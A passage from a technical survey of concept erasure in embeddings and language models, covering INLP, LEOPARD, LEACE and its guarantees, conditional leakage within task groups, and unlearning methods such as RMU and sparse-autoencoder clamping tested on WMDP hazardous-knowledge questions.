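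Their results also cast doubt on the radial-kernel test of INLP. After they had erased one direction linearly, a support vector machine with a radial kernel still identified gender with 96% accuracy. The same type of classifier fell to chance after INLP, which had deleted many more directions. But the neural network's success on those vectors shows that gender information remained, and the support vector machine may have missed it partly because of poor settings.

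Nonlinear erasure did no better than linear erasure on the association test for arts and science either. The size of the association fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one.

### Matching whole distributions

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) returns to ordinary projection. Its method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the entire distributions of two groups match, including their spread and shape, whereas mean projection makes only their averages equal.

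It measures the mismatch with a kernel k that gives a high score to vectors that are close together:

D = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

If the two groups have the same distribution, a word is as similar on average to words from the other group as to words from its own, and D is zero. With the Gaussian kernel that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, D for the full distributions is zero only if those distributions are identical. In practice, the method estimates D from a sample and makes that estimate as small as it can.

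The user decides how many dimensions to keep. The method works best in two stages. First, a linear eraser called LEACE makes the averages equal, and then LEOPARD matches the distributions. The table gives results for gender in a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding. All the accuracies are for neural networks, and the last column is the correlation with people's judgements of word similarity.

| Erasure | Dimensions deleted | Accuracy on gender | Word similarity |
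|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.70 |
| LEACE alone | 2 | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 50 | 80.6% | 0.68 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 100 | 65.2% | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 175 | 51.8% | 0.64 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 250 | 50.4% | 0.60 |

Linear erasure alone barely hindered the neural network. The combined method had to delete 175 of the 300 dimensions to bring the network within two points of chance. Judgements of word similarity survived this fairly well, but the general arrangement of the words changed more. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared the half of the vocabulary nearest to each word before and after erasure. The overlap was 76%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

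A projection can therefore hide gender from at least some neural networks if it deletes enough. The amount it must delete may depend on the network. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained theirs for at most 20 passes through the data, and longer training might recover more. Differences in training may also partly explain why a neural network reached 96.3% after LEACE but only 81.6% after mean projection, although both methods make the group averages equal. Such scores are a fair comparison of erasers only when the same team tests them in the same way.

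Dialect in tweets was harder to erase. The tweets had labels for African-American or Standard American English, which researchers use as a stand-in for race. With 15 of 300 dimensions left, a neural network still identified the dialect label with 57.2% accuracy. By then, accuracy at classifying the tweets as happy or sad had fallen from 75.8% to 70.2%.

### Decisions about people

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether erasure with INLP changes a classifier's decisions, which is what matters in applications such as résumé screening. They used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The classifier predicts the profession from the biography. If it recognises 80% of the male surgeons but only 65% of the female ones, the gap in true positive rates for surgeons is 0.15. Ravfogel and colleagues combined the gaps for all the professions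 into one figure, their root mean square.

The researchers represented each biography by a hidden state from BERT, an early transformer model, and ran 300 rounds of INLP. A property that is unpredictable across a whole dataset may still be predictable within a subgroup, such as nurses. To reduce this conditional leakage, they trained each round's gender classifier on the biographies from one randomly chosen profession. They then retrained the profession classifier on the projected vectors.

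Erasure removed about half of the measured unfairness, cutting the combined gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy at predicting professions also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. Before erasure, the classifier tended to favour women in professions with many women and men in professions with many men. This tendency weakened, as the correlation between the gap and the share of women in a profession fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

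This improvement is consistent with the neural network's success on the word vectors, because the profession classifier was linear and INLP removes linear information. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the protection doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers.

Erasure lowers accuracy more when the property is closely tied to the task. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues varied how strongly dialect was associated with happy or sad tweets. When each dialect made up half of each class, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16 and accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The original classifier presumably reached 84% partly by using dialect as a shortcut. But 67% is well below the 76% it reached without that shortcut, so INLP probably also removed information about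 sentiment.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the harder case of a nonlinear profession classifier on the biographies. When they kept 250 of BERT's 768 dimensions, the combined gap fell from 0.156 to 0.106 and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%. They had to keep only 50 dimensions to reduce the gap to 0.082, roughly half its original size, and accuracy fell to 54.1%.

Newer methods keep more of the useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress each vector and another to reconstruct it from the compressed version and the person's gender. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it.

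Their method left gender predictable from the biographies' BERT vectors with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At about the same level of erasure, they measured 56% to 61% accuracy for profession with the method from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), which directly reduces nonlinear dependence between the vectors and the property being erased. Saillenfest and Lemberger had reported 65.5% with LEOPARD.

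Simai and colleagues also prove that their method removes all information about the property, linear or not, if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is completely independent of the property. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof further assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the property. Biographies violate this assumption whenever men and women are unevenly spread across professions, because a person's profession is then evidence of their gender.

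## What a linear projection can guarantee

One mean projection was enough to stop a linear classifier from predicting gender because it made the average vector the same for every class. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if these averages are equal. The proof covers every linear predictor, which testing individual classifiers could not do. It does not cover nonlinear predictors or predictions within a subgroup, such as texts about virology.

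### Equal averages defeat linear predictors

Suppose each text has a vector x and a label, hazardous or benign. A linear predictor computes a score b + w·x. Training chooses b and w to minimise the average loss, where the loss is a penalty for scores that favour the wrong label. The usual losses are convex, meaning the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their losses. A constant predictor has w = 0, so it gives every text the same score, b, which can only reflect how common each label is.

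In the theorem, linear guardedness means that, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor.

Half of the proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number of them. The average loss is always at least the loss at the average score. In a class whose average vector is m, the average score is b + w·m, so

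average loss in the class ≥ loss at the score b + w·m

If every class has the same m, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor that gives every text the score b + w·m. So no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

For the other half, suppose that hazardous texts average m₁, benign texts average m₀, and the two differ. If a fraction p of the texts are hazardous, the gradient of the average cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers) with respect to w, taken at the best constant predictor, is −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). This isn't zero, so moving w a small step in the direction m₁ − m₀ gives a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

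Equal averages also mean that every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the label. A developer can therefore check for linear guardedness by computing averages, without training a classifier.

### The LEACE formula

Many projections make the class averages equal, since any linear map will do if it sends the differences between them to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new vectors. Its formula is

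x′ = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. Reading from the right, the formula has three steps:

1. Whitening. Multiplying by W rescales and mixes the entries so that the data have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, the table of the entries' variances and covariances.
2. Projecting. Q picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the differences between the class averages.
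3. Unwhitening. W⁻¹ converts that part back to the original coordinates, where the formula subtracts it from x.

With two classes, the formula simplifies. Let d be the difference between the class averages and let c = Σ⁻¹d. Then

x′ = x − [c·(x − μ) / (c·d)] d

Replacing c with d gives mean projection, apart from a constant shift. Both methods move each vector along d, but by different distances.

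Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally common points. The first entry x₁ and the label Z are independent, each either 1 or −1, and the second entry is x₂ = x₁ + Z.

| Label | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

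The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d = (0, 2). The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which gives c = (−2, 2). For the point x = (1, 2), c·x = 2 and c·d = 4, so LEACE subtracts half of d, leaving (1, 1).

Both methods erase the label completely here, because points with different labels now coincide. Mean projection changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2, and LEACE by only 1, because mean projection deletes all of x₂, while LEACE uses the correlation between the entries to remove only the part of x₂ that can't be predicted from x₁.

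The projection in LEACE is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points onto a surface at a slant instead of at right angles. An oblique projection can make vectors longer. In early experiments, hidden states at some layers of some models grew until the program could no longer compute an output. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the matrix of a right-angled projection whenever the total variance would otherwise grow. The mixture still makes the class averages equal because both matrices do.

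### Gender in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues had used with INLP. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance by removing one dimension from BERT's last hidden states. An earlier method, RLACE, came close but took about 100 times as long, because it searches for a projection by training a classifier against an eraser. INLP didn't reach chance without changing the vectors a lot.

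Erasure lowered accuracy at predicting a person's profession only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and cut the combined gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction, while accuracy rose only to 78.1%.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers all men and women together. The gap compares men and women within one profession, where information about gender can remain.

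### Scrubbing every layer

An eraser at one layer can't stop a model from using a property at the layers before it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which erases a property at every layer. They fit LEACE to the first layer's hidden states, edit those states, and run the next layer on the result. They then fit a new eraser to that layer's output and repeat this through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might miss part of the property when applied together.

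Small edits make linear erasure practical. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly predictable. Removing that many dimensions at every layer would turn a model's output into gibberish.

Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They measured how many bits each model needs to encode one byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. For comparison, they tried deleting the same number of random directions and using SAL, an erasure method that makes the class averages equal but ignores correlations between entries.

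| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Scrubbing with LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| Scrubbing with SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The models clearly rely on parts of speech, since random deletions did almost no harm, but it is harder to tell how heavily. SAL did far more damage than LEACE although both remove the same linear information, so much of the damage from SAL must come from losing other useful features. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Grammar is involved in almost every prediction, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower properties. These results don't show how a model would fare after losing a narrower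 subject such as virology.

### What equal averages leave open

Suppose an erased hidden state has one coordinate left. Hazardous texts are split evenly between −1 and 1, and benign texts between −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, so the vectors are linearly guarded. A linear predictor trained with cross-entropy on equal numbers of each learns a weight of zero and gives every text a 50% probability of being hazardous. Yet the rule "benign if |x| is greater than 2" classifies every text correctly.

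A neural network can easily compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and many networks apply the function max(0, ·) at every layer. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so a model whose hidden states are linearly guarded at one layer may still use the property at the next. Nonlinearity is also why a neural network could still predict gender after INLP.

Even some linear rules do better than chance here. The rule "benign if x is greater than 2" correctly classifies all the hazardous texts and half the benign ones, for an accuracy of 75%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns average loss. A benign text at −3 is far on the wrong side of the boundary, so a convex loss penalises it heavily. Linear guardedness therefore means that standard training won't find a useful linear predictor, but it doesn't limit the accuracy of a threshold chosen by other means.

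An eraser that also blocks nonlinear predictors has to match the whole distributions of the two groups, as Saillenfest and Lemberger try to do with LEOPARD. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this in general without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. They point out that in the worst case the vectors could contain the property in encrypted form, so an eraser would have to remove information that nobody can feasibly find.

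### Leaks through a classifier with many answers

People usually use erased vectors to train a classifier for some other property. For example, they erase gender, train a classifier to predict a person's profession, and hope that its predictions no longer depend on gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether this hope is justified for log-linear models such as logistic regression, which turn linear scores into probabilities.

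The hope is largely justified if the classifier has only two answers. The answer depends on whether a linear score exceeds a threshold, so any guess about a person's gender based on that answer is also a linear rule applied to the original vector, and guardedness already covers those rules. The formal proof uses a simplified family of models that output only two probability values.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a version of this guarantee based on accuracy. If the two groups are equally common and no linear classifier predicts group membership with more than 52% accuracy, then any linear yes-or-no classifier outputs "yes" for the two groups at rates that differ by at most 4 percentage points.

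With more than two answers the argument breaks down. Imagine four clusters, with hazardous texts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and benign texts at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0). Now take a classifier with four answers, whose scores are

x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂

Each score is highest in a different quadrant, so the classifier's answer identifies the cluster. The first and third answers mean "hazardous", and the other two mean "benign". Every score is linear and has the same average in both groups, but choosing the highest of the four is nonlinear and can compute "exclusive or", which no single linear rule can do.

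Ravfogel and colleagues generalised this example. If flat boundaries divide the data into regions that each contain only one value of the erased property, then the predictions of some multiclass log-linear model reveal the property almost perfectly.

A language model's last step is a classifier of this type, with one answer for each token in its vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that choosing among the tokens' scores is a nonlinear operation, even though the scores themselves are linear. An eraser at the final layer therefore can't guarantee that the model's choice of words is independent of the erased property. This contradicts the argument in some earlier papers that the last step can't recover an erased property because it is linear.

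Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with RLACE. Classifiers trained to predict professions revealed little about gender when they had only two possible answers. The researchers then trained classifiers to choose whatever labels would best reveal gender, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly. This worst-case test shows that such labels exist, but not that a classifier trained for an ordinary task would learn them.

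### Leakage within a task group

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conditional leakage when the erased property is associated with a task that the vectors should still support. It distinguishes two ways of inferring the property. If most of the hazardous texts in a collection are about virology, learning that a text is about virology is evidence that it is hazardous. The paper calls this imputation, and no eraser can prevent it if the subject stays visible. Conditional leakage is what a vector reveals beyond that about whether a text is hazardous, among texts on the same subject.

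They proved that linear guardedness across the dataset and linear guardedness within each task group can't both hold if the vectors keep a linear signal about the task. The proof takes a few lines. Let W be 1 for virology texts and 0 for others, and let Z be 1 for hazardous texts and 0 for benign ones. Write π₁ for the share of hazardous texts that are about virology and π₀ for the share of benign ones. Suppose that a linear score reveals nothing about Z beyond what W reveals, so that it averages g₁ on virology texts and g₀ on others, whether or not they are hazardous. Then

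average score of hazardous texts = g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀)

average score of benign texts = g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀)

The two differ by (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀). Guardedness across the dataset requires this difference to be zero. If virology is more common among hazardous texts, π₁ − π₀ isn't zero, so g₁ must equal g₀ and the score can't distinguish virology from anything else. Any linear score that does distinguish it must leak Z within at least one of the two groups.

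In an invented example, virology accounts for 80% of hazardous texts and 20% of benign ones. One coordinate of the hidden state equals W, which is 1 for virology texts and 0 for all others, so it averages 0.8 over hazardous texts and 0.2 over benign ones. An eraser that knows each text's label makes these averages equal by subtracting 0.6 from the coordinate for every hazardous text. The coordinate then equals W − 0.6Z, where Z is 1 for hazardous texts and 0 for benign ones.

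| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, hazardous | 1 | 0.4 |
| Virology, benign | 1 | 1 |
| Other, hazardous | 0 | −0.6 |
| Other, benign | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.2 for the hazardous texts and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for the benign ones. A linear predictor trained on the whole collection with a convex loss therefore does no better than a constant prediction. But among virology texts, hazardous ones are at 0.4 and benign ones at 1, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them perfectly. The erasure created this leak, because the coordinate couldn't separate them at all beforehand.

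LEACE doesn't need labels for the texts it edits. If it could edit only this coordinate, it would set every text's value to the overall average, which would remove the leak but also virology.

Stronger erasure doesn't resolve the conflict. He and colleagues proved that even if the vectors are independent of Z, so that nonlinear predictors can't recover it either, they must leak Z within a task group if they keep any information about an associated task. Leakage can also occur without an association. If W and Z are independent coin flips and the erased vector contains only their "exclusive or", the vector alone reveals nothing about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly.

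Weak dependence between the erased property and the rest of the information may harm erasure only a little. Simai and colleagues gradually increased this dependence in a simulation of their own nonlinear method, and erasure worsened only slightly when the dependence was weak.

### Faces and chest radiographs

He and colleagues measured conditional leakage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The attackers were linear classifiers and neural networks, and some attackers also received the true value of the task label W.

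Their first experiment used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". In each of 85 pairs of labels, they treated one as the task and the other as the property to erase, and they applied LEACE to vectors from four image models. On new faces, linear attackers without W averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. Attackers who knew W and could use a neural network averaged 0.860 to 0.900. By this measure, 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained.

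Most of this leakage is nonlinear, and the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness accounts for only a small part of it. With vectors from CLIP, one of the models, a linear attacker who knew W averaged 0.579, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

The second experiment imitates a hospital that shares vectors instead of X-ray images. Other researchers may use the vectors to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but the hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Tubes and pneumothorax are strongly associated. In 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

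He and colleagues compared LEACE with a corrected version, task-conditional LEACE. The table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. In the first two rows, the attacker could use either a linear classifier or a neural network.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
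| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors still revealed information about the tube that the diagnosis does not. The second row shows that among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker could predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. An auditor might miss this by comparing only the overall scores, because the attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, while someone who knew only the diagnosis could reach 0.886.

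LEACE also made the linear detector much worse at identifying pneumothorax, especially in patients who had been treated with a tube. Its AUROC for distinguishing pneumothorax images from normal images without a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614 when the pneumothorax patients had a tube, but only from 0.886 to 0.808 when they did not. Similarly, in the illustration above, making the averages equal lowered the score of hazardous virology texts from 1 to 0.4, so a linear virology detector would be more likely to miss them.

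### Erasing within each group

Task-conditional LEACE makes the average vectors of items with and without the property equal within each task group, rather than across all items. It finds the difference between the two averages in each group, then removes these differences with the same whitening, projecting and unwhitening as LEACE. With two task groups, it removes at most two dimensions. The developer needs task and property labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply it to unlabeled vectors.

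In the virology illustration, this eraser would leave the original coordinate unchanged, because its value is 1 for both hazardous and benign virology texts. The coordinate would still reveal a text's subject, which people could use to guess whether the text is hazardous. Task-conditional LEACE therefore does not provide guardedness across the dataset.

This exchange worked well on the radiographs, where the corrected eraser cut the linear detector's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. On the faces, the improvement over all 85 pairs, which He and colleagues had planned to test, wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of those pairs were only weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third, the new method removed about two thirds of the loss that came from comparing faces with and without the erased attribute.

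Another approach is to separate the property from the task before erasing it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how entangled two properties are by erasing one with LEACE and checking how much harder the other becomes to predict. They then train a transformation that reduces the entanglement and apply an existing eraser to the result. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup by an average of 21.89 points across their tests, with about the same leakage.

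The eraser that did the most harm in He and colleagues' tests uses each item's own label. It subtracts the overall difference in averages, as in the virology illustration, and researchers had proposed it for protecting medical images. Erasing this way made treatment easier to predict from the vectors. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for the tube rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and by 0.066 and 0.142 with two other models.

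A developer who wants a model to keep ordinary virology but lose the dangerous part needs to erase the distinction between hazardous and harmless texts within virology. A chance-level score from a probe trained on a mixture of subjects wouldn't show that this had worked, because hazardous virology texts could still be easy to tell from harmless ones.

### New inputs

LEACE makes the class averages exactly equal only on the examples used to fit it. A linear probe trained and tested on those examples must score exactly 0.5, so that score is no evidence that LEACE works on other data. In tests by He and colleagues, linear attackers did slightly better than chance on new faces.

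The remaining difference comes from estimation error, since averages computed from a sample differ a little from the true ones. He and colleagues estimate its size. If the vectors have k dimensions, the fitting sample has n examples and a share p of them have the property, the squared difference that remains after whitening is roughly

(k − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

The difference that remains after projection doesn't depend on how strong the original signal was. It grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as the sample grows. For normally distributed data, it gives a rough upper limit on a linear attacker's AUROC. With 768 dimensions and groups of equal size, the limit is about 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.52 for a million. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 examples, it is about 0.82. Real attackers do worse because they have to estimate the remaining direction from their own data.

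Small groups are a particular problem for task-conditional LEACE because it estimates a separate difference for each group. Few patients without a pneumothorax have a chest tube, so the eraser had only about 100 examples of such patients. In the group without a pneumothorax, a linear attacker reached 0.651 after task-conditional LEACE, compared with 0.608 after ordinary LEACE.

To find out how much of the leak came from estimation error, He and colleagues fitted both erasers to the vectors that the attacker would try to read. The linear attacker's AUROC in that group fell to 0.502 with task-conditional LEACE, but only to 0.564 with ordinary LEACE. Estimation error therefore explains task-conditional LEACE's leak, but part of ordinary LEACE's leak would remain no matter how much data the developer had.

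The estimate also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the fitting sample. An eraser fitted to research papers may leave hazardous and harmless exam questions with quite different averages, and fitting it to more papers wouldn't fix that.

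## How directions are used to remove hazardous knowledge

Most methods that researchers have tried on hazardous knowledge add to a hidden state, whereas LEACE and INLP delete part of it. The additive methods push the hidden states for hazardous text so far along some direction that later layers can no longer use them. Methods closer to deletion have either barely changed WMDP scores, done more harm to other knowledge, or targeted harmful answers instead of the knowledge behind them.

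### RMU

Li and colleagues first called their method CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. It pushed the hidden states for hazardous text in a direction meant to make the model respond like a novice. Further experiments showed that the choice of direction didn't matter and that CUT worked by increasing the norm of the hidden states. They replaced the novice direction with a random one and renamed the method RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning.

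RMU trains a copy of the model and keeps the original for comparison. Let a be the original model's hidden state for a token at a chosen layer, and a′ the copy's hidden state for the same token. RMU draws a random unit vector u at the start and never changes it. Training then minimises

(average of ‖a′ − cu‖² over the forget set) + α × (average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the retain set)

The first average is the forget loss. It is zero only if every token of hazardous text has the hidden state cu, a vector of length c that points along u. The second is the retain loss, which penalizes changes to the hidden states for other text, and α sets its weight. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues calculated both losses at layer 7, trained only layers 5 to 7, and set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. For the larger Yi-34B, they calculated the losses at layer 15 and set c to 300. Yi's hidden states for hazardous biology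 grew sharply in length after about 200 training steps, while those for ordinary biology stayed about the same length.

The two vectors from the first worked example show how RMU differs from debiasing. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) maps (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6) and (3, −1) to (2.4, −1.8), so the vectors remain different. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, RMU trains both vectors towards (6, 8). If training reached this target exactly, every hazardous token would have the same hidden state at that layer, and later layers couldn't distinguish one hazardous question from another.

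RMU also makes hazardous text easier to recognise, because it moves that text's hidden states far from all the others. A successful eraser would instead make hazardous and harmless text indistinguishable in the hidden states. A model can therefore do badly on WMDP after RMU even though a linear classifier could easily detect from the model's hidden states that a question is hazardous.

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods. LLMU trains the model to do worse on the forget set, SCRUB trains it to give different outputs from the original model on that set, and SSD shrinks the weights that matter most to the set. MT-Bench is a test of conversation graded by GPT-4.

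| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology | MT-Bench | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 58.1% | 63.7% | 7.33 | 44.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 44.7% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 39.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 51.2% | 43.8% | 1.43 | 39.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 40.7% | 50.2% | 5.48 | 35.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 57.1% | 31.2% | 7.10 | 28.2% |
| Yi-34B | 72.6% | 75.3% | 7.65 | 49.7% |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 70.6% | 30.7% | 7.59 | 29.0% |
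| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.2% | 74.8% | 8.30 | 52.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 67.1% | 34.0% | 8.17 | 30.8% |

The older methods damaged general ability more than RMU did and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. RMU was also selective between subjects. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, and Zephyr scored 45.8% on the WMDP chemistry questions both before and after RMU.

Later results with RMU are less consistent. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tests it on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The paper uses a combined score, with a maximum of 1, that rises as WMDP accuracy falls towards chance and as MMLU accuracy rises above chance. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but by no more than 0.01 on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3. The best value of α varied a lot between models.

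Atil and colleagues' own variant adjusts α during training and replaces the squared distances with cosines, so the loss depends only on a hidden state's direction, not its length. It scored 0.43 on Mistral, 0.33 on Qwen and 0.35 on Olmo. On Llama it scored zero, which means MMLU accuracy had dropped to about chance. The three successes fit poorly with the earlier finding that RMU works by making hidden states longer, though training for direction can also change length. Because the variant changed both the loss and the treatment of α, we can't tell which change helped.

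### Adding and removing a concept direction

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, compared adding a direction with removing one. They trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones and took its weights, scaled to length 1, as a truth direction w. In one version of their method, the target for a hazardous token's hidden state is a + cw. In the other it is

a − c(a·w)w

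With c = 1, this is the projection formula. Unlike in debiasing, the model learns to produce the projected vector, so its weights change. Here are the results for Zephyr-7B, with the same method applied to a random direction for comparison.

| Change to hidden states for hazardous text | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Add a random direction | 25.6% | 55.9% |
| Add the truth direction | 28.2% | 54.9% |
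| Remove a random direction | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| Remove the truth direction | 32.9% | 52.0% |

Adding either direction reduced WMDP accuracy almost to chance. Removing a random direction did little, as Dang and colleagues had predicted. They proved that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the size of Zephyr's hidden states, the probability of a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than three in a billion by their formula.

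Removing the truth direction reduced WMDP accuracy a lot, but left it about 8 points above chance. It also lowered MMLU accuracy more than adding the direction did, and it made the model worse at rejecting common misconceptions. On one version of TruthfulQA, the model's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 26.1%, whereas adding the direction raised it to 44.9%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to debiasing hazardous knowledge, but it is still some way off, because the deleted direction represented truth and was not specific to biology or hacking. The training may also have done more than project out that direction. In a similar experiment on sentiment, removing a random direction lowered Zephyr's WMDP accuracy to 37.7%. On average, a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, so deleting it should have little effect. A large c or a side effect of training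 is a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy.

### Turning down features

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct test of deletion. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number, usually zero, that measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call the pair a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable topic. Setting f₁ to zero subtracts f₁d₁ from the hidden state. If d₁ has length 1, projection subtracts (a·d₁)d₁, so the two operations are the same when f₁ equals a·d₁. Setting f₁ to a negative number −k subtracts (f₁ + k)d₁, which changes the feature's contribution to the hidden state from f₁d₁ to −kd₁.

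Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried both on two small Gemma models. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the WMDP biology questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For the first model, that left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

One feature they examined closely responds to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, and it was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99, and setting it to −5 changed little. The probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall until the value went below −30.

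Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing features is ineffective and that setting them to negative values is necessary. Their detailed evidence comes from one feature on one question, but it agrees with what happened to word embeddings. Deleting one direction leaves the others, and in this case the rest of the hidden state was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Even the successful intervention worked for only 19 of the 24 orders of the options. It also replaced one confident answer with another, whereas a model that had lost the fact might be expected to guess.

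Using 10 to 20 features, they reduced accuracy on the biology questions about as far as RMU did. Clamping (fixing features at chosen values) harmed answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less. RMU also made the first Gemma model answer "A" to 62% of questions, up from 25%.

The features may have served only to trigger the intervention, in which case any large push would have had the same effect. Other researchers had suggested that RMU works this way, because they could restore much of the knowledge by deleting a single direction. Farrell and colleagues tested the idea by keeping the same triggers but pushing along random features. Unlearning worked just as well on the first Gemma model but became much weaker on the second, so the particular directions mattered there.

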